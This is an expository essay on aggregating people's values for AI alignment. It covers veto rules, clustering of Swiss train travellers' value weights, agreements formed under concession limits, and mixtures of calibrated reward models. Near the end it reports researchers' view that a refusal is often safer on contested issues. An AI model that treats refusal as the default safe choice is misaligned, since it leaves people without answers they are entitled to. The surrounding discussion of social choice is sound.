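*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct comparisons between rules. Each agent reports a utility for every option and a threshold above which it finds options acceptable. The rules then decide which options society should find acceptable, rather than picking a single winner. They can accept all the options or none.

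An option may be unacceptable because too few agents approve of it. The obvious test is a fixed threshold, such as approval by half the agents. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that evaluate each option independently of the others, treat agents alike, treat options with identical utilities alike, and never reject an option because one more agent approves of it.

A threshold does not account for how much an option harms the people who object. Under the disapproval veto core, a group can block an option if none of its members approve of it and they all prefer the same set of options to it. For a group S in a population of n, that set must contain more than 1 − |S|/n of all the options. Twenty such people out of 100 can therefore block an option if they agree that more than 80 per cent of the options are better. The rule's weakness is that 90 people may disapprove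 of an option and still be unable to block it if they disagree about which options are better.

The approval-weighted veto core fixes this by comparing the objectors with the number of people who approve of the option. Objectors S can block an option with s_c approvals if

$$\frac{|S|}{s_c}\ >\ 1-\mu(B_S),$$

where μ(B_S) is the share of options that everyone in S prefers to it. If 20 people object and 80 approve, the objectors now need to prefer more than 75 per cent of the options, which is only slightly easier than before. If 51 object and 49 approve, the left side is greater than 1 and they can always block it. Every accepted option therefore has the approval of at least half the agents. Simply doubling each group's power under the first veto rule would achieve this too, but a tenth of the population could then guarantee the exclusion of 20 per cent of the options, compared with 11 per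 cent under the approval-weighted rule.

The disapproval Smith set covers cases where a clearly better option is available. It compares options in pairs and counts an agent in favour of c over d if the agent approves of c but not d, or disapproves of both but likes c more. An option survives if it beats or ties with every other option, directly or through a chain of such comparisons. If any options have everyone's approval, only those survive.

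Dong and colleagues applied these rules to five preference datasets, two of which are in the table. In CoVal, from OpenAI's collective alignment project, people ranked four responses to an ethical question and could flag any as unacceptable. In the kidney data, 301 people reported how much various patient features should matter when allocating kidneys.

| Rule | CoVal: accepts an option that most people reject (of 319) | CoVal: accepts an option that a minority could veto (of 319) | Kidney: accepts an option that a minority could veto (of 60) |
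|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by half the agents | 0 | 50 | 37 |
| Disapproval veto core | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Smith set applied after the approval-weighted veto | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Could veto" means could veto under the disapproval veto core. The zeros for the approval-weighted rule follow from theorems, so they are not evidence that the rule is better. The other numbers are more informative because they measure how often the conflicts arise. In 16 per cent of the CoVal cases, a simple majority threshold accepted a response that a minority could have vetoed. The choice between the two rules would matter in those cases, although a majoritarian could reasonably reply that minorities should sometimes lose.

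The third principle had the largest effect. In 175 of the CoVal cases, there was at least one response that everyone approved of. In at least 132 of those cases, each rule without this principle also accepted responses that somebody rejected. On the kidney data, adding the Smith set left barely more than one of 100 patient profiles acceptable. That may be too strict for a rule meant only to exclude indefensible options.

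The results also depend on what counts as approval. Flagging was optional in CoVal, so a response that nobody flagged may have been acceptable to everyone or may just not have bothered anyone enough to flag it. For the kidney data, Dong and colleagues assumed that each person approved of any patient profile with a positive score under that person's weights. They also had to construct the approvals for a third collection, based on Moral Machine. Large differences between two rules can therefore depend on approval thresholds that the participants never set.

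### The rule, the people and the questions

The effect of the rule varied greatly between cases. Replacing a majority vote with average weights changed about 2 per cent of decisions on the Moral Machine data. When Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the values of Dutch residents, changing the consensus exponent turned a clear leader into a five-way tie. The rule matters little when most people lean the same way, but much more when large groups hold opposing views or when the rule gives extreme views special weight.

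Changing who takes part can have a large effect even if the rule stays the same. At 412 Food Rescue, the staff, who had nearly half the votes, put more weight on travel time and recent deliveries than the other groups did. A separate average for each group would have shown these differences under any reasonable rule. In the Paris participatory budget, more than nine in ten residents did not vote, and no way of counting the other residents' ballots can recover what they wanted.

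The method a designer uses to elicit values can even change which values are recorded for one person. When an employee of 412 Food Rescue compared pairs of organisations, she thought about daily operations and gave priority to travel time. When she wrote a scoring rule, she gave priority to poverty and income. The model based on her comparisons predicted 92 per cent of her later choices and her scoring rule predicted 86 per cent, so both described her fairly well. She chose the model based on her comparisons because it was closer to what she thought mattered in practice, though she also liked the scoring rule because it pushed her to think beyond operations.

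None of these projects varied the rule, the participants and the questions together, so the cases don't establish which matters most in general. They do suggest settling the participants and the questions before the rule. Once a designer has collected people's preferences, trying five rules instead of one takes little extra work and shows which decisions depend on the rule. But if the wrong people answered, or the questions led them to think about the wrong things, the designer has to start again.

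## Must there be a single collective preference?

A group needs a single collective preference only when its members have to share one result, such as a tax rate or a chatbot's default answer. Otherwise they can live under separate agreements, which researchers have developed several methods for finding. These methods leave less to aggregate, but someone must still decide how many agreements to allow and how to combine preferences within each. Some critics object more fundamentally that combining preferences is the wrong task even when everyone needs the same answer.

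### Standards for a role

A rule that takes only preferences as input ignores the reasons behind them. Suppose two residents oppose a hostel for refugees, one because the site floods and the other out of dislike for refugees. A vote counts their objections equally. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that combined preferences may therefore not match what is valuable, what makes people better off or what is morally acceptable. The model of Sierra and colleagues keeps some of the reasons by recording a separate degree of preference for each value, but those reasons disappear once a function merges the degrees.

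Some values may also be impossible to measure on a common scale. Someone torn between a job near their family and a more interesting job elsewhere may still be torn after one employer adds 100 euros to the salary. If the jobs had had exactly equal utility, the person would now prefer the one with the raise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with intervals or with several numbers. A group can still average intervals, but the result may not determine a decision. If Ana's degree of preference for a change lies anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and Ben's is -0.4, the mean lies anywhere from -0.1 to 0.1. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone's preferences obey expected utility theory.

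Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that its stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. This can work even when people's preferences conflict. For example, two people who disagree about tax rates can agree that a tax-advice program should state the law correctly. Because different systems would have different standards, nobody would have to work out the combined preferences of humanity.

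The difficulty returns when standards conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives a medical example with several principles, including reducing the patient's anxiety. Annotators, the people who judge responses for training, prefer different responses if they rank these principles differently. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that the principles either conflict or favour neither response in a substantial part of the data that annotators produce. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* finds the same gap in projects that answered OpenAI's call for public input. Most of the teams tried to produce general principles, but agreeing on principles doesn't settle what to do when two of them contradict each other.

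"Agreed" also needs a definition. If everyone must consent, any one person can block a new standard. If a majority is enough, the group is using a voting rule again. Contractualists, who ask what people could reasonably accept, can avoid both problems, but then someone has to judge what is reasonable.

### Fair treatment of claims

Developers often want an AI system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that such goals give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and fail to justify its behaviour to the people it affects. They want AI systems to follow principles that come from fair processes, so that a society whose members disagree about values can justify the principles publicly.

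Weighing people's claims instead of their preferences can change the verdict. Suppose a thousand people would enjoy an AI-written joke that spreads a false rumour about a café owner. If we add up utilities, the enjoyment of a large enough audience outweighs the harm to the owner, but if the owner has a claim not to be defamed, the size of the audience doesn't matter.

A defender of aggregation can reply that a rule may give some claims priority over any number of preferences, much as leximin gives priority to the worst off. In a broad sense, any process that turns people's views into one set of principles is an aggregation function. But the function only maps views to results. Two towns could apply the same function, one that had heard the café owner and one that hadn't, and people could reasonably call only the first town's procedure fair.

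Choosing a procedure can be hard for the same reasons as choosing a rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes the task as finding fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements. Google DeepMind (2020) presents three ways to find them: an overlap between people's existing moral beliefs, a choice behind a veil of ignorance, and social choice. Aggregation is therefore one of the candidate procedures.

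*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* favours having people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy, so that they can't tailor them to their own interests. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, the researchers report that people who chose this way favoured principles that help the worst off. The veil makes each person's choice more impartial, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone chooses alike. Harsanyi and Rawls, for example, reached different rules from similar thought experiments.

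Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that current methods lack legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about morality. They criticise training on written principles as well as crowdsourcing and training on human feedback, so replacing preferences with principles does not meet their objection. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise says that a society must ask who should choose the rules, as well as which rules are right. It recommends fair public deliberation and expresses hope that better processes for this will emerge.

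### Discussion before the count

An aggregation function takes the preference profile as given, but people often change their minds when they talk to each other. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished reasoning alone about what is justified from actually arguing with the people affected, who can object.

In Ana, Ben and Chloe's majority cycle, each project is somebody's last choice. Suppose they discuss running costs and come to see the library as a compromise between a cheap park and an expensive pool. Chloe then moves the library from last place to second. The library now beats each of the other projects by two votes to one, so the cycle is gone.

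A discussion about noise might instead have made the park look like the compromise. Ben would have moved the park up from last place, and it would have won. If the pool had looked like the compromise, Ana would have moved it up, and it would have won. So discussion can remove a cycle, but the choice of topic can then decide the winner. People may still have good reasons for their new rankings, but whoever sets the agenda has some of the influence over the result that an aggregation rule would otherwise have.

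Discussion can also end without agreement, and a group with a deadline must then vote. Even the Habermas Machine, whose participants tended to move closer to agreement, uses an election to choose between draft statements.

AI systems could simulate the discussion. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a proposal for systems to anticipate counterarguments from the people they affect. It adds that simulations by language models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions, and that Habermas himself wanted real discussion with those affected.

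*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) reports 600 debates between pairs of AI agents about how to divide scarce resources among eight patients. In several cases, the final allocation met fairness criteria that neither agent's opening proposal had met. The debates didn't always help. Under the setting that gave priority to the worse off, neither agent produced good allocations by that standard. The result is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that satisfy its conditions for every profile of preferences, whereas the debates only improved some allocations. The researchers also chose the fairness criteria, so the debates don't show which criteria a group should use.

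### Shared meanings and several value systems

People who rank values differently may still agree about what each value means. Two rail passengers can agree that one route is cheaper and another faster, but disagree about whether price or speed matters more. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to describe a society in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. Their method learns one shared scoring function for each value and a different set of weights for each cluster of people.

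The method first tries to reproduce people's judgements about each value, such as which of two routes is more comfortable. Subject to that, it looks for clusters with a high value of

$$\frac{C}{1-R}.$$

R is the share of a person's choices that their cluster's weights predict, averaged over people. C is the share of choices on which the two most similar clusters disagree. The algorithm assigns each person to the cluster that best predicts their choices, refits the scores and weights, and repeats. It also makes occasional random changes to help it avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

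The scores and weights have to be learned together because the order of the options on each value does not determine how far apart their scores are. Suppose options a and b score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two values, and option c lies between them on both. If c scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 rank a above b above c. If c scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights can produce that ranking, although the order on each value is the same. The learned weights therefore depend partly on the scores that the algorithm selected to make those weights fit.

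Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. They assumed the travellers cared about time, cost and comfort, and that comfort depended on the number of changes and the frequency of trains. A single value system predicted 80.7 per cent of choices, and three clusters predicted 84.5 per cent. The single value system put almost all its weight on comfort. The researchers suspect this happened because they had not defined which route was more comfortable when one had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains.

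| Cluster | Travellers | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The clusters make sense given the purpose of the trips, which the algorithm had not used. Business trips made up 23 per cent of the time cluster but 9 per cent of the whole sample, and shopping trips were about twice as common in the cost cluster as overall.

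The number of clusters is harder to justify. Two was the best number according to the formula, but two clusters predicted only 81.5 per cent of choices, so the researchers chose three. Two other tests raise doubts about whether the data require separate clusters. When the researchers relaxed the requirement that scores match the agreed meanings, a single value system predicted 89.5 per cent of choices. An ordinary reward model that ignored the values reached 96.4 per cent. Some of this accuracy may be memorisation, since the networks had more than 2,500 adjustable numbers to fit 3,492 choices. But some of the apparent disagreement between travellers may come from describing them with three simple values and fixed weights.

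*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions. The algorithm learns a policy for each cluster and asks people to compare examples of the resulting behaviour. In a firefighting simulation, 15 agents had five different value systems. The algorithm usually found four clusters, which predicted 96.8 per cent of new comparisons, compared with 92.2 per cent for a leading rival. In a driving simulation, 28 agents had 14 value systems, and four to six clusters predicted 90.8 per cent of new comparisons, compared with 89.0 per cent for the rival.

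The conditions favoured the method because the simulated agents combined values with fixed weights, as it assumes. In the driving test, even a successful result put agents with different value systems in the same cluster. Clusters with different value systems also sometimes ended up with the same policy, and separating people by their values is useful only when it changes what the system does for them.

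### Agreements with limits on concessions

Instead of choosing the number of groups, a designer can let it depend on how far people are willing to compromise. Each agent in the method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues has a limit on concessions, and the groups form in steps:

1. Each agent starts with its own value system and links to others whose value systems are close enough for both agents' limits.
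2. Each agent moves slightly towards the agents it is linked to and slightly back towards its own original view. The pull back weakens over time.
3. Agents drop links to anyone who is now too far away, and link to anyone who is now close enough.
4. The process repeats until everyone in each linked group has the same value system.

In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and care about safety to different degrees. If they must agree on a single rating, 3.05 gives the highest total utility, -36. If nobody links to anyone whose rating is more than 3 points away, the first friend keeps the rating of 7 and the others agree on 2.50, which raises the total to -8. But if the friends want to travel together, they still have to decide whether to take the car.

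The limits don't cap how far an agent moves in total, because step 3 compares agents' current positions with each other, not with their original positions. Suppose five people rate something 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with equal weights and limits of 1.5 points. Each person links to their neighbours, and the chain gradually converges on 3. The people who started at 1 and 5 have then moved 2 points, which exceeds their limits. Checking each agreement against everyone's original view would prevent this.

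In the experiments, the researchers gave everyone the same limits on how far they would concede, based on the distances between pairs of value systems, instead of asking people for their own limits.

| Limit | Groups among 876 Dutch residents | Groups among 36 countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

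Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compare the separate agreements with the single agreements for p = 1 and p = ∞. For which values bear on which energy options, residents' utilities under p = ∞ were between -12.33 and -8. The separate agreements gave most residents higher utilities, but the utilities varied more. For the importance of each value, the two tightest limits also left far fewer residents with very low utility.

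Making groups smaller inevitably raises utility to some extent. An agent alone in a group keeps its own value system and gets the highest possible utility, 0. Utility measured this way is always highest when every agent is alone, so it can't be used to decide how many agreements a society should have. The researchers preferred eight groups to 45 because the utilities were nearly as good and the result was easier to interpret.

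Separate agreements for different groups can reveal conflicts that a single agreement hides. With eight groups, turning the municipality into an energy supplier for the whole country ranked first in one group and last in another. When the method split the countries into two groups, non-religious people's judgement of same-sex parents was -0.38 in one and 0.32 in the other. A single figure near zero would suggest indifference despite this strong disagreement. The paper attributes the more favourable figure to the more religious countries, which is probably a labelling error.

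### A mixture that reproduces disagreement

When developers don't know which annotator gave which answer, they can't sort people into groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several reward models, each with a weight. The aim is for the models that prefer one response to another to have a total weight equal to the share of people with that preference. They measure error by the average of

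$$\big(\hat p(y_1,y_2)-p^*(y_1,y_2)\big)^2,$$

where p* is the share of people who prefer response y₁ to y₂, and p̂ is the total weight of the models that do.

If people split 60–40 between two responses, a single model that only ranks them has to side with one group, so its squared error is at least 0.16. Two models with opposite preferences, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, together have no error.

A few models can approximate the preferences of even a large population. Suppose we draw k people at random and give equal weight to a model of each person's preferences. If a share p of the population prefers the first response in a pair, the models' estimate of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 models must therefore have an average squared error of 0.01 or less. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always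 find a set with no error, even when the true shares for every pair are known.

The practical method trains one model at a time. Each new model learns from the errors of the existing ones, and then all the weights are readjusted. On four datasets, two to four models had less error on new prompts than any single ranking could have, and improvements levelled off at about six models. In one dataset, the disagreement came from other AI models' scores, not from human annotators.

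The comparison is between a mixture and a single model that only ranks responses. A Bradley–Terry model can also represent a 60–40 split, by giving one response a reward about 0.4 higher than the other. But training a language model to maximise that reward would still push it towards the majority's response, which a mixture can avoid.

Different sets of rankings can also produce the same pairwise shares. Suppose half the town ranks the park above the library above the pool, and the other half has the reverse order. Every comparison splits 50–50, and the library is nobody's first choice. An equal mixture of two models, one ranking the library above the park above the pool and the other ranking them in reverse, would match these comparisons perfectly. But it would put the library first half the time and would never put the park first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding such errors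 requires richer data, such as people's favourites from larger sets.

The system also has to turn a mixture into answers. It can present several views, combine them in one statement, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Picking at random is close to drawing an agent by lot. Combining views requires a rule for reaching consensus, and letting users choose requires a default for those who state no preference. On highly contested issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, though they warn that apparently neutral answers can hide biases.

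The developer must also decide whether to remove extreme models. Halpern and colleagues define an outlier by how often a model disagrees with people, compared with the model that disagrees least. If nine people always agree and a tenth always takes the opposite side, a model of the tenth person disagrees with the population nine times as often as a model of the majority. Removing that model may exclude a dangerous view, or it may exclude the needs of a minority, such as the only person who needs a ramp.

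### When everyone needs the same result

Separate agreements work best when their effects stay within each group. A route-planning app can rank trains differently for each cluster of travellers without harming anyone else. But if a navigation system sends hurried drivers past a school, the drivers' agreement isn't enough, because the route also affects the children. The larger group, which includes the children, needs a common rule for such effects, even if every driver can choose a different system.

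A railway also can't run a separate timetable for each of the three Swiss clusters. If it averages the clusters' weights to decide what to improve, it can count each cluster in proportion to its size or count all three equally.

| Value | Clusters weighted by size | Clusters weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Time | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Cost | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Comfort ranks first whether clusters are counted by size or equally, but time and cost swap places. If each cluster's weights were the average of its members' weights, counting clusters by size would give the same result as averaging over all travellers directly. Counting clusters equally has the same weakness as the group-aware consensus on Polis. Splitting the comfort cluster into two identical halves would raise the weight of comfort from 0.41 to 0.54, even if no traveller changed their mind.

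The choice also affects who benefits. Travellers in the cost cluster had incomes about 9 per cent below average and were less likely to have a car. Weighting clusters by size ranks cost, their main concern, last, while weighting them equally ranks it second.
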